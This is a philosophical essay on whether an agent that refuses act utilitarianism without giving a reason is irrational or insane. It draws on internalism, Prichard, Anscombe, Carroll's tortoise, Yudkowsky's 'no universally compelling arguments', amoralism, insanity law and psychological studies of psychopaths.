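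The two sets of results may conflict less than they appear to. Strandberg and Björklund asked what *could* be true of Anna, while Björnsson and colleagues asked what *is* true of her. Someone might think it possible to make a moral judgement and not be moved, and still conclude from Anna's complete indifference that she probably doesn't mean what she says. Strandberg and Björklund's question tests internalism more directly, because internalism is a claim about what is possible. But they acknowledge that participants may not have interpreted "could" as intended.

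Philosophers are divided too. Of the 1,429 philosophers who answered the question about moral motivation in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 41.01% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 39.33% externalism. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* gives the survey's figures for metaethicists as 41.18% for internalism and 44.80% for externalism. In the 2009 survey, 45 of 102 metaethicists favoured internalism and 37 externalism. This difference may not mean that metaethicists changed their minds, because the 2020 survey covered many more departments. However, among all philosophers at comparable departments, support for internalism fell from 34.91% to 29.63%, while support for externalism rose from 29.75% to 33.18%.

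### What internalism would change about the refuser

Suppose that weak internalism is true. The refuser can explain which acts are right according to act utilitarianism, defend the theory in debate and give other people excellent moral advice, without being moved by any of it. As Dung points out, internalists don't usually deny that such an agent could exist, and it might even be a professor of moral philosophy. They deny that it is making genuine moral judgements. The refuser can agree that it doesn't judge its holiday wrong in the internalist's sense, know that the holiday has every feature that leads others to call it wrong, and still take the holiday.

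The correction does affect which criticisms apply. If the refuser believes that its holiday is wrong, as externalists allow, a critic has to show that the refuser has a reason to act on this belief. If moral judgements are beliefs that necessarily motivate, the unmoved refuser doesn't have the belief, and a critic can ask whether it is ignoring good evidence for act utilitarianism. If noncognitivism is true, the refuser lacks something more like a desire, and Hume's followers would say that reason doesn't require it to have one.

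Smith's conditional version implies that anyone who sincerely judges an act right and is not moved to do it is practically irrational. But it leaves open whether an unmoved agent is irrational or has not made the judgement. Smith chooses the second description for amoralists, who he thinks try to make moral judgements and fail. The charge of irrationality also depends on his incoherence argument, which applies only to a refuser that believes it would want to give its money away if it were fully rational. To show that every refuser is incoherent, he would have to show that any agent that understands act utilitarianism must come to have that belief.

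## How to classify refusal without a reason

Critics often complain that an agent that refuses act utilitarianism can't give a reason for refusing. This is a fault only if the agent needs a reason. It may need one to disbelieve the theory but not to decline to act on it, or vice versa.

### When disbelief needs a reason

An agent can decline to believe a claim without thinking it is false. Nobody has evidence against the number of stars in the Milky Way being even, but that isn't a good reason to believe it is. Similarly, a refuser that finds the arguments for act utilitarianism too weak can suspend judgement without having an objection to the theory.

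Disbelieving act utilitarianism means believing that it is false, and this belief needs support like any other. The support doesn't have to be a flaw in the theory. Suppose the refuser thinks act utilitarianism and nine rival theories are equally well supported, and at most one of the ten can be true. Its credence in each should be at most 0.1, so it should think act utilitarianism is probably false even if it has no particular objection to the theory. To change the refuser's mind, a utilitarian would have to show that act utilitarianism is better supported than its rivals.

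People can also reasonably reject an argument without being able to say where it goes wrong. Zeno of Elea argued in the fifth century BC that Achilles could never overtake a tortoise with a head start, because whenever he reached the place where the tortoise had been, it would have moved on. Mathematicians took more than two thousand years to develop a rigorous theory of infinite sums, but people could reasonably reject Zeno's conclusion before then because they had seen fast runners overtake slow ones. The refuser can reject the arguments for act utilitarianism in the same way only if it is more confident of something that conflicts with them, such as that the surgeon's killing is wrong, than it is of their premises.

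The refuser is structurally irrational if it grants that anyone who understands the case for act utilitarianism ought to believe the theory, but still withholds belief, because its attitudes then conflict. Some philosophers think that evidence can permit a belief without requiring it. A refuser that thought this about the evidence for act utilitarianism could coherently decline to believe the theory.

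### Whether refusing to act needs a reason

Agents can't suspend action as they can suspend judgement. While the refuser puts off deciding what to do with its thousand pounds, the strangers remain ill. Philosophers disagree about whether the refuser needs a reason to leave them ill, or whether its critics need to give it a reason to help.

H. A. Prichard thought that moral requirements need no further justification. Hurka (*Underivative Duty*, 2014) notes that Prichard shared his main views with other philosophers of his period, but thinks Prichard often stated and defended them best. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), Prichard imagines someone who finds his obligations irksome and asks why he should carry them out. Prichard thinks philosophers have given only two kinds of answer, and that both fail.

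One answer is that doing his duty will make the man happy. If he believes this, he will want to do his duty, just as he wants to take medicine that will cure him, but he still won't have learned that he ought to. The other answer is that dutiful acts are good or have good results. Prichard replies that this isn't why we think we ought to do them, because we can see that we ought to deal justly with two people even when injustice would produce more good. If the act itself is said to be good, Prichard says its goodness comes from its motive. If that motive is a sense of duty, the goodness presupposes the duty and can't explain it, and if it is a kind desire, the desire's goodness doesn't make the act a duty.

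Prichard thinks people recognise obligations directly, as they recognise that a three-sided figure must have three angles. They may need some facts first. For example, you might see no reason to give a man a present until you remember that he once did you a kindness. But once you remember, Prichard thinks it is "illegitimate" to demand proof of the obligation. Similarly, if someone begins to doubt whether he knows that 7 × 4 = 28, a general test for knowledge won't help. He would have to know that he had passed it, which would require another test, and so on without end. Prichard thinks he should do the sum again. Likewise, someone who doubts that he ought to pay his debts should get into a situation where he owes money, or vividly imagine one.

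This doesn't help act utilitarians, because Prichard rejected their theory. He thought there were plainly many separate obligations, not just one. He might instead ask the refuser to think about the sick strangers until it saw that it ought to help them. If it still saw no obligation, he would have to say that it hadn't thought carefully enough or was morally undeveloped. He offered no independent way to check this, and someone with the opposite convictions could say the same about him.

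Black and Tiffany, in *Moral Philosophy Does Not Rest on a Mistake* (2007), point out that Prichard's early paper is often unclear about whether someone doubts that an act is an obligation or doubts that there is any reason to fulfil our obligations. They argue that his later work separates the two questions and is mainly about reasons. But the comparison with arithmetic is convincing only for doubts about whether an act is an obligation. Imagining a debt may persuade a man that he ought to pay it. If he already agrees that he morally ought to pay, but wants to know what reason he has to do what he morally ought, thinking about the debt again is unlikely to help.

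Tilley (2009), in *Dismissive Replies to "Why Should I Be Moral?"*, describes such a person. Al believes that everyone has moral duties, whatever they want. He has no sympathy and no pangs of conscience, and he asks for a reason to do his duty. He expects people to answer that it's wrong not to, so he wants them to show that this is a reason for him. Some philosophers call his question silly because, they say, the wrongness of an act is obviously a reason not to do it. Tilley replies that if this were obvious, anyone who doubted it would be making a crude error or have a cognitive defect. Yet many clear-headed philosophers do doubt it, and most of those who believe it think it needs an argument.

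Tilley seems right that Al's question deserves an answer. It doesn't follow that anyone who finds no reason to obey morality may reasonably refuse to, though Foot's early view might suggest this. People can have reasons they don't find, as Sam does when he lifts the glass of petrol. Unlike Sam, the refuser knows all the relevant facts, but if there are external reasons, it could still be overlooking one.

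When the refuser books its holiday, it has at least a motivating reason, which is to enjoy itself. It would be refusing for no reason at all only if it left the thousand pounds in a drawer, wanted nothing from keeping the money, and still wouldn't give it away.

### Eight kinds of refusal

"It has no reason" can describe kinds of agent that have little in common. For each kind, the table gives an example, a way to recognise it, and a verdict.

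| Kind | Case | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended judgement | The refuser finds the arguments for act utilitarianism too weak and has no view about whether it is true. | Would stronger arguments persuade it? | Rational, if the arguments really are too weak |
| A reason felt but not yet stated | The surgeon's killing seems wrong to it, but it can't say why. | Does the feeling go away when some feature of the case changes? | Can be rational |
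| A basic difference in aims | It cares about the beach and not about the strangers. | Does it still not care after full information and reflection? | Coherent, but mistaken if there are external reasons to help |
| Weakness of will | It thinks it ought, all things considered, to give the money away, and spends it. | Would it welcome a standing order that gave the money away first? | Incoherent |
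| Picking between options that tie | Two charities would do equally good things with the money, and it turns one down. | Would a slight improvement in that charity change its choice? | Rational |
| Whim | It says no because it feels like saying no. | Does it change its answer when something important is at stake? | Harmless over trifles, but mistaken here if there are external reasons to help |
| Refusing an inference | It accepts the premises of an argument for act utilitarianism and agrees that the conclusion follows, but it won't accept the conclusion or give up a premise. | Will it revise anything when someone points this out? | Incoherent |
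| Refusal no one can make sense of | It spends the money on saucers of mud and sees nothing good about having them. | Can it say what appeals to it about this? | May not be something it wants at all |

Weakness of will is easy to confuse with a difference in aims, because an agent with either may say that giving is right and then keep the money. The two agents differ in what they think they have most reason to do. The weak-willed agent thinks it had most reason to give, so it might be grateful to anyone who removed the temptation, for example by setting up a standing order to donate the money. The agent with different aims would cancel the order, because it thinks it has more reason to keep the money.

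Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser discussed ties between options in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). A shopper who wants one of two identical tins of soup has a reason to take a tin but no reason to take the one on the left, and it would be irrational to go hungry for lack of a reason to prefer one. Act utilitarians can accept picking a tin, because their theory permits either option when both would produce the same total well-being. But one can't pick a belief this way. If the evidence for act utilitarianism and for Kantian ethics is equally strong, the refuser should be equally confident in both. It may still have to act before it has decided between them, and it could then pick one to act on.

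### Reasons that people feel but cannot state

Most native speakers of English say "a big red house" and not "a red big house", but few can state the rule they are following. The refuser may be in a similar position if the surgeon's killing seems wrong to it and it can't explain why. Psychologists have tried to find out how often people make moral judgements without having a reason for them.

In a famous but never formally published study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 students. In one of their stories, a sister and brother, Julie and Mark, sleep together once while travelling in France. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the experience, feel closer afterwards, keep it secret and decide not to do it again. Only 20% of the students thought this was acceptable, and 13% accepted the behaviour of a woman in another story who cooks and eats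 a piece of a corpse that her hospital laboratory is about to burn.

The interviewer then argued against whatever reasons the students gave. If they mentioned birth defects, for example, he reminded them of the contraception. Many students abandoned one reason after another and finally said they couldn't explain why the act was wrong but still knew that it was. The researchers called this "moral dumbfounding". Haidt concluded that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterwards, as a lawyer looks for arguments to support a client.

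The students may have had better reasons than the interviewer allowed. Daniel Jacobson argued in 2012 that Julie and Mark took a serious risk with their relationship. It turned out well, but driving drunk is reckless even if the driver gets home safely. In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman found that participants tended not to believe that the siblings' act was harmless. Other participants thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. When the researchers set aside everyone who endorsed either kind of reason, only 4 of 53 participants still seemed dumbfounded, and only one of those four still did after the researchers questioned them about inconsistencies in their answers.

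But Cillian McHugh and colleagues objected in 2020 that people may agree with a reason a researcher offers without having based their judgment on it. They ruled out dumbfounding only when a participant had both mentioned and endorsed a reason, and in two of their three studies they also checked whether participants applied the principle about harm consistently. Few did, and by these standards some participants were dumbfounded after all.

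The two sets of findings differ on how many people lack reasons, partly because the researchers disagree about what counts as having one. Researchers on both sides accept that someone can respond to a reason without being able to state it in an interview. So the refuser's inability to name a flaw in act utilitarianism doesn't prove that it has no reason to disbelieve the theory.

One can look for an unstated reason by changing the case. Suppose the hospital visitor volunteers to die so that the five patients can live, and the killing no longer seems wrong to the refuser. The refuser was then probably responding to the visitor's lack of consent in the original case. If the killing seems just as wrong however the details change, the refuser may be applying a rule against killing or only feeling disgust. To distinguish these, the test must also include cases that are disgusting but harmless.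 The test can't show that the reason is a good one, because a person's prejudiced judgments can also depend reliably on some feature of a case.

### When a want stops making sense

An agent may refuse for no reason and still be easy to understand. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe considers people who are asked why they did something, such as doodling, and answer "for no particular reason". She says the question still applies, just as the question of how much money I have in my pocket still applies when the answer is "none". An agent that refuses on a whim could also answer "for no particular reason".

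Anscombe, however, thinks there are limits to what people can want. She invites anyone who disagrees to tell somebody "I want a saucer of mud" and, when asked what for, to say that he doesn't want it for anything. Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, calls this "wanting weird stuff". Anscombe thinks that a listener who took the remark seriously would try to find out what seemed desirable about the mud. It might feel pleasant or symbolize something, or the man might just like to have something of his own. If he rejects every suggestion, it is no longer clear what he means by saying he wants it.

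In *On Desiring the Desirable*, E. J. Bond quotes two conditions from Anscombe. The person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good", and that good must really be one of the many forms of good, though he may be wrong that the object has it. If a man wants mud because he thinks it will soothe his skin, we can understand him even if it will give him a rash. But we couldn't understand him if he wanted it because it contains an odd number of grains, unless he could tell us what is good about odd numbers.

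Quinn's man who turns on every radio he sees raises a slightly different problem, because we can predict what he will do. If he said he couldn't bear the silence, his behaviour would make sense. But he has no such reason, so his urge explains his behaviour in roughly the way a reflex explains a kick. A refuser might similarly be disposed, for no reason, to shake its head whenever anyone mentioned utilitarianism. That would be a fact about its behaviour, and it isn't clear that it would amount to rejecting anything.

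Anscombe's standard excludes less than one might expect. She thinks Satan's declaration in *Paradise Lost*, "Evil be thou my good", makes sense, though many people think it doesn't, because Satan could say that what is good about it is his freedom from submission. The refuser could say something similar. If it keeps its money in a drawer because it won't submit to a theory, it has a familiar motive.

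Some philosophers think even this standard is too strict. In *The Guise of the Good* (1992), David Velleman complained that Anscombe's Satan, who pursues evil only because he sees something good in it, is "a rather sappy Satan". Velleman thinks people can want things precisely because they are bad, as they sometimes do in a fit of rage or despair. If he is right, an agent might refuse to help the strangers without seeing anything good about refusing. We might still understand its mood, though we couldn't understand its refusal as an attempt to get something worth having.

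On either view, a want can make sense and still be terrible. We easily understand why people want revenge or enjoy cruelty, but we would be baffled by someone who wanted to collect saucers of mud, even though this would be harmless. Our failure to understand a want also doesn't prove that the agent is confused, because its experience may be very different from ours. For example, a species that found mud delicious would understand the want in Anscombe's example.

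### The tortoise's refusal

The most famous refuser in philosophy is a tortoise. In a short dialogue from 1895, Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has Achilles catch up with the tortoise from Zeno's race. The tortoise accepts two claims from a proof in geometry:

* (A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to one another.
* (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are each equal to a third length.

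It then challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept the conclusion:

* (Z) Those two sides are equal to one another.

Achilles asks the tortoise to accept a further claim, (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C and has him write it down with the others, but it still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then asks it to accept (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. It accepts D too. Achilles says "Logic would take you by the throat, and force you to do it", but the tortoise only asks him to write down another claim. Months later Achilles is still writing, and the tortoise thinks they have reached step 1,001.

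Achilles was right to ask for C, because the tortoise might not have noticed that Z follows from A and B. But adding more claims of the same kind can't help. If A and B entail Z, they do so without C, and someone who won't draw a conclusion from two premises won't draw it from three. Philosophers usually conclude that a rule of inference isn't another premise, and that at some point one has to use a rule and not merely agree to it.

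Suppose the refuser accepts that one ought always to do what a fully informed and impartial observer would prefer, and that such an observer would always prefer the act that produces the most well-being. It agrees that act utilitarianism follows, but it won't accept act utilitarianism. Gilbert Harman pointed out that logic shows that the premises can't both be true if the conclusion is false, but doesn't determine what to believe in such a situation. If the tortoise had measured the triangle and found that one side was longer, it should have questioned A or B. Similarly, the refuser may reject the first premise because it decides that an impartial observer isn't the right judge of how to treat one's own children. Its position is then coherent. It is incoherent only if it keeps both premises, agrees that they entail the theory, and still declines to believe the theory.

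The same regress can arise for action. If the refuser agrees that the strangers' illness gives it a decisive reason to pay for their treatment, a critic may add that it therefore ought to pay, and then that it has a decisive reason to do what it ought to do. These additions don't strengthen the case, because they only repeat that the illness is a reason to pay.

Followers of Hume like this story. In *La logique peut-elle mouvoir l'esprit?*, Pascal Engel agrees with the tortoise that no norm of reasoning or conduct can by itself move the mind. But he doesn't think we must therefore give up the authority of *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A, then B". The tortoise can refuse to follow the rule and still be wrong to refuse. If norms of action have authority too, the refuser's ability to ignore them doesn't show that they lack it.

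### Arguments that would persuade every possible mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, defends a more general version of the tortoise's point in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008). He claims that for any argument, there is a possible mind that doesn't accept it. One of his reasons is the number of possible minds. A trillion bits can specify up to 2 to the power of a trillion of them, and a claim about all of these has that many chances to be false. This reason isn't conclusive, because some claims are true of infinitely many things. For example, there are infinitely many triangles, and they all have three sides.

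Yudkowsky's better argument starts from the premise that a mind is a physical system. Suppose that a mind accepts an argument when one of its transistors outputs +3 volts. Someone could build an almost identical mind with a trapdoor under that transistor. When the transistor outputs +3 volts, a little grey man climbs out and changes the output to −3 volts, so the second mind doesn't accept the argument. Nothing about the argument can stop someone from building this second mind. Yudkowsky concludes that arguments can't compel, and that whether an argument persuades a mind depends on how that mind works.

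In *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013), Hallquist argues that the existence of minds that reject every moral argument doesn't show that there are no moral truths or that morality is only a matter of opinion. Yudkowsky's claim that no argument persuades every possible mind applies to every subject. Some possible minds reject *modus ponens*. Others expect the future to be unlike the past, and they treat the constant failure of this reasoning as a reason to keep using it. Another possible mind can never be persuaded that the earth is more than a few thousand years old, but this doesn't make the age of the earth a matter of opinion.

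A commenter on Hallquist's essay thought he had missed what worries people. They already know that an argument can't persuade a rock, but they want to know whether moral arguments would persuade every sufficiently sane and intelligent mind, as the arguments for quantum mechanics presumably would. The commenter thought not, because such a mind might care only about making paper clips. Another reader suspected that "sufficiently sane" just meant "accepts the arguments we accept". A third suggested defining it as a strong enough tendency to draw true conclusions from many kinds of evidence. This definition isn't circular, but if there are moral truths, an agent that never recognises any of them is missing one kind of truth, and someone has to decide whether that is enough to make it less than sane.

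Hallquist's reply shows that "some minds would reject it" doesn't imply "it isn't true". So the refuser's mere existence is no more evidence against act utilitarianism than the tortoise's is against geometry. But the comparison doesn't show that moral arguments are as good as mathematical ones. A mind that rejected *modus ponens* everywhere could hardly book a flight, whereas the refuser can manage its whole life without accepting any moral theory. Hallquist would answer that a mind could get along well in general and still be hopelessly wrong about one subject. That is possible, but we can independently confirm that the creationist and the flat-earther are mistaken, and we have no such way to confirm that the refuser is.

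### Principled objectors and indifferent amoralists

In *Amoralism and the Justification of Morality* (2001), Sadler distinguishes two kinds of amoralist, the principled objector and the amoralist from indifference. Friedrich Nietzsche could be an objector, since he thought that ordinary morality held back the most creative people. An objector has a reason that others can dispute. They might point out that many great artists were kind, or ask why creativity matters so much more than suffering. The indifferent amoralist has no such objection. He resembles Svavarsdóttir's Patrick, who agreed that he ought to help a persecuted stranger but couldn't be bothered.

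Sadler argues that ordinary moral people can become amoralists of either kind without giving up their claim to be rational. For instance, an aid worker who has seen too many famines may gradually stop caring about the next one, though her beliefs haven't changed and she reasons as well as ever. Sadler rejects Smith's and Korsgaard's arguments that such people must be incoherent, and Hare's suggestion that they don't really make moral judgements. A defender of external reasons could accept all of this if "rational" means coherent, and add that the aid worker now overlooks reasons she used to recognise.

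Sadler also thinks that neither kind of amoralist is best understood as demanding a justification for morality, unlike Tilley's Al, who wants an answer to his question. Sadler believes that any justification of moral demands has to come from within a particular moral outlook or way of life, so anyone who offers a proof to people who have left that outlook misunderstands why they left. This seems right about the aid worker, who might need a long rest more than an argument. It is less clearly right about the principled objector, who may be willing to keep arguing.

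A critic who can't tell which kind of amoralist the refuser is could offer it a less demanding morality. A refuser that objects to act utilitarianism because it leaves no room for a life of one's own should be interested in a theory that requires it to give away only a tenth of its income, while an indifferent refuser won't want to give away even that.

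## Whether refusal is a sign of insanity

People sometimes call an agent insane when they can neither persuade it nor understand it. The word adds something to "irrational" or "wicked" only if it means something different. Irrationality is a fault in how someone's attitudes fit together or respond to reasons, and wickedness is a fault in someone's aims or character. Insanity, in ordinary speech and in law, is a disorder that deprives people of some basic mental ability, such as telling what is real. The surgeon who intends to quit smoking but keeps her cigarettes is irrational but not insane. A man who attacks a stranger because voices have convinced him that the stranger is a demon is insane, but he may be trying to protect people. A hired killer who plans carefully and sleeps well is wicked but may be sane.

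Going on holiday is weak evidence that the refuser is insane, since most people with a thousand pounds to spare do much the same. We might be more tempted to call an agent insane if it rejects every moral requirement or doesn't care what happens to anyone.

### Moral insanity and the law

In 1835 the English physician James Cowles Prichard used the term "moral insanity" for patients whose feelings, temper and habits were disordered although they reasoned well and had no delusions. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, treat his account as an early description of psychopathy. But "moral" could then mean "emotional", and many of Prichard's patients were melancholy or over-excited rather than wicked. His lasting idea was that people can be insane even when their intellect is sound.

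The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley developed this idea in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). His patients were charming, often intelligent, and talked sensibly about right and wrong. They also lied, stole and ruined their own lives for little gain. Cleckley thought their apparent sanity hid a serious disorder, and that they used words like "love" and "shame" without having the experiences that give those words meaning.

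Courts use a narrower idea of insanity, because they have to decide whether to hold someone responsible for a crime. In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten killed the prime minister's secretary under the delusion that the government was persecuting him, and a jury acquitted him. After a public outcry, senior judges set out the M'Naghten rules, under which a defendant is insane if a disease of the mind caused such a defect of reason that he didn't know what he was doing, or didn't know that it was wrong. English courts later took "wrong" to mean "against the law", so a murderer who knows that murder is illegal can't use this defence merely because he doesn't care.

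Under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), which many US states have drawn on, defendants are not responsible for a crime if a mental disease or defect left them without "substantial capacity" to appreciate that the act was wrong or to obey the law. A lawyer could argue that psychopaths know murder is wrong without appreciating it. But the code excludes any abnormality that shows itself only in repeated criminal or otherwise antisocial conduct, so a long criminal record is not itself a defence.

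### Wolf's proposal and the case of JoJo

Wolf (1987) argued in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* that sanity includes the ability to recognise right and wrong. She was responding to philosophers who thought that people are responsible for whatever they do out of values they endorse on reflection. Her counterexample is JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo adores his father, spends his childhood watching him work, and grows up to have people imprisoned, tortured or killed on a whim. When he reflects on how he lives, he wholly approves. Wolf thinks he is still not responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong.

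For JoJo to be responsible, Wolf requires only that he be sane, not that he have created his own character, which nobody can do. She defines sanity as at least a minimal ability to understand the world as it is. Following the M'Naghten rules, she includes in this both knowing what one is doing and knowing whether it is right or wrong.

On this definition, a refuser that agrees its holiday is wrong is sane, because it has recognised the wrong. A refuser that disbelieves act utilitarianism is probably sane too, even if the theory is true, because someone can be mistaken about a disputed theory and still have a minimal grasp of right and wrong. An agent that could see nothing wrong with torture would more easily count as insane.

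Wolf thought most people would share her judgement about JoJo, but Faraci and Shoemaker report in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) that experimental data on people's intuitions do not seem to support this. Philosophers also disagree about whether a person who can't see moral reasons is to blame. According to Wonderly's *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, Scanlon thinks we can criticise a rational creature that understands that its act will injure people and judges that this is no reason against it. Gary Watson replies that resentment is a way of demanding better treatment, and that it makes no sense to address this demand to someone who can understand it only as a threat.

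Wolf's definition could also lead people to treat moral disagreement as mental illness. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a doctor in Louisiana, claimed that enslaved people who ran away had a disease he called drapetomania. Soviet psychiatrists later diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and counted a wish to reform society among its symptoms. If sanity includes seeing what is right, people who are confident in a mistaken moral view can sincerely judge anyone who rejects it to be insane.

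Wolf recognised this difficulty and answered that our only grounds for thinking we are saner than JoJo, or than the slave owners of the 1850s, are that people widely agree with us and that we get on successfully in the world. But Cartwright's neighbours largely agreed with him, and JoJo manages well enough. A defender of Wolf could say that a definition can be correct even if people misapply it, and that Cartwright misapplied this one because running away from slavery was not a mistake. That seems right, but then a doctor has to answer the moral question before making the diagnosis, so nobody can use the diagnosis to show that the refuser is wrong about morality.

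### What psychopaths know about right and wrong

Psychopaths are the closest human equivalent to an intelligent agent that rejects morality. Clinicians usually identify them with the psychologist Robert Hare's checklist, scoring a person from 0 to 2 on each of twenty items, including superficial charm, callousness and impulsivity. According to Wonderly, the average person scores about 4, a score of 30 is enough for a diagnosis, and less than one percent of people are psychopaths. Psychopaths don't usually have delusions, and many reason well enough to manipulate others skilfully.

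In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths can distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, using a method described in *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014). Children as young as three say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that pulling someone's hair would still be wrong. Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other patients in British high-security psychiatric hospitals. The psychopaths tended to say that neither act would be acceptable, whatever anyone in authority said. If psychopaths don't understand what is special about harming people, one would instead expect them to say that both acts would be acceptable with permission.

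This result has two possible explanations. The psychopaths may have been unable to tell the two kinds of rule apart, or they may have been able to but condemned everything to convince the hospital that they had reformed. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to rule out the second explanation. They gave 109 prison inmates a list of acts and told them how many were moral wrongs, so that nobody could do well by condemning everything. The inmates' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, though IQ and some components of psychopathy did. Critics reply that the new task is easier, so it might not detect a subtle deficit.

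Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), used moral dilemmas instead. They compared 14 psychopathic offenders in the Netherlands with 23 other offenders and 35 men without convictions. Each man read 21 dilemmas, including the footbridge case. All three groups were more willing to cause harm at a distance than at close quarters, with no significant difference between the groups. In a stressful test, however, levels of the hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths. The researchers concluded that psychopaths understand the difference between right and wrong but don't care about it.

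That conclusion is stronger than the data support. With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a real difference. In four of the eleven dilemmas about harming one person to help others, the psychopaths were 20 to 40 percentage points more willing to act. The researchers also asked "Would you do it?", which is a question about choice, not about right and wrong. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues found that people with more psychopathic traits differed in what they would choose to do but not in what they judged acceptable.

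Marshall and colleagues combined 23 studies, with 4,376 participants in total, and found a correlation of 0.14 between psychopathy and unusual answers to moral questions. Psychopathy therefore accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the results count against a pronounced moral deficit, and that any differences are probably subtle.

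Even the small correlation is hard for act utilitarians to interpret. In the studies of moral dilemmas, the researchers counted a willingness to kill one person to save several as the unusual answer, but an act utilitarian would often call it correct. If act utilitarianism is true, these studies are slight evidence that people with more psychopathic traits answer such questions better than others do, though perhaps because killing bothers them less rather than because they care more about the people they would save.

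Psychopaths may have a deficit that standard moral dilemmas don't reveal. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, point out that people can solve these dilemmas by applying an abstract principle. When they asked specifically about causing emotional distress, psychopathic traits did affect the answers. Another possibility is that psychopaths know what society condemns but have different standards of their own. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that asked some people what they found acceptable and others what society would find acceptable. Its results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ from others both in their own standards and in what they think society accepts.

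Some researchers doubt that psychopathy is a useful category. Larsen (2025), in *Psychopathy Unmasked*, argues that the science behind the diagnosis is weak and that courts misuse it. According to the publisher's summary, studies have consistently found that psychopathic offenders are neither meaningfully more dangerous than other criminals nor psychologically different from them. If he is right, the diagnosis does little to explain why anyone rejects morality. But other researchers report differences. In one 2016 study, researchers scanned the brains of about 250 inmates as they considered moral questions, and the Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* describes the finding as a "distinct neural signature" of psychopathy.

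### Whether psychopaths are a problem for moral rationalism

Shaun Nichols argued in 2002 that psychopaths pose a problem for the view that morality depends on reason. Psychopaths seem to reason well, but Blair's results suggested that they fail to grasp the difference between moral and conventional rules. Young children and many people with severe cognitive disabilities grasp it, so a failure of reason seems unlikely to explain the psychopaths' difficulty. Nichols thought their lack of emotional response to suffering explains it better.

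Rationalists can reply that psychopaths don't reason well. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that their practical reasoning is impaired. They are impulsive, overestimate their own abilities, and often repeat behaviour that is no longer rewarded. She thinks this makes it harder for them to take the necessary means to their ends and to see what would follow if everyone acted as they do. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, also finds the evidence compatible with rationalism, noting that psychopaths often use means far out of proportion to their ends. Robert Hare describes a man who decided to buy beer on his way to a party but found he had left his wallet at home. Not wanting to walk back, he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed a petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant.

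Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti doubt that such mistakes are always failures of reason. In experiments where people have to learn which choices lead to losses, psychopaths may do badly because they don't notice the relevant information. Like Sam with his glass of petrol, someone who fails to notice that a card has started to lose money doesn't know what the means to his end are, so he hasn't refused to take them.

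Kennett and Maibom also have to explain why psychopaths are so much worse at morality than at looking after themselves. Plenty of people are impulsive, overconfident and bad at planning, and most of them would never beat up a stranger to get money for beer. Coates (2017) suggests a different defence in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*. He draws on Antonio Damasio's research to argue that people need feelings to respond to reasons, so an emotional deficit can also be a deficit in responding to reasons. Coates therefore doesn't need to find a separate flaw in psychopaths' reasoning. But a follower of Hume will say that he has relabelled a missing feeling as a failure of reason.

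Zavaliy (2012), in *On Rational Amoralists*, argues that nobody has found a satisfactory sense in which people are irrational simply because they are amoral. If "irrational" means being bad at achieving one's own aims, he thinks the charge is empirically false, because research shows that some amoralists are highly intelligent. One of his examples is the serial murderer Ted Bundy, who offered a rather sophisticated justification of his crimes. If it means having the wrong ultimate aims, Zavaliy thinks the charge is conceptually problematic, because it assumes that people have reasons unconnected to anything they value.

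Bundy is a doubtful example of someone who was good at achieving his aims. In 1979 he turned down a plea bargain that would have spared him the death penalty, and Florida executed him ten years later. Someone can defend murder articulately and still have poor judgement about his own life. But Zavaliy needs only one amoral person who manages well, and it would be surprising if there were none, especially as most research is on people who got caught. The second half of his argument relies more on Williams's view of external reasons, so it will persuade people who already share that view, but not Parfit or Worsnip.

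The later research on psychopaths' moral knowledge changes the dispute. Nichols used Blair's results to argue that psychopaths don't fully grasp morality, and his critics mostly tried to explain the same deficit differently. If psychopaths can tell right from wrong, there may be little deficit to explain, and Nichols loses some of his evidence that moral judgement depends on emotion. But rationalists who think that violating morality is always incoherent face a harder case, because a person who knows what is wrong, plans competently and doesn't care is much closer to the refuser. Rationalists who think only that everyone has a reason to be moral can say that such a person ignores that reason.

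### The circularity problem

It is circular to say that the refuser rejects morality because it is insane if the only evidence of its insanity is that it rejects morality. The British social scientist Barbara Wootton criticised the concept of psychopathy for the same circularity in 1959. Psychiatrists, she argued, inferred a man's mental disorder from his antisocial behaviour and then explained the behaviour by the disorder. Molière had mocked this sort of explanation in a play where a student says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

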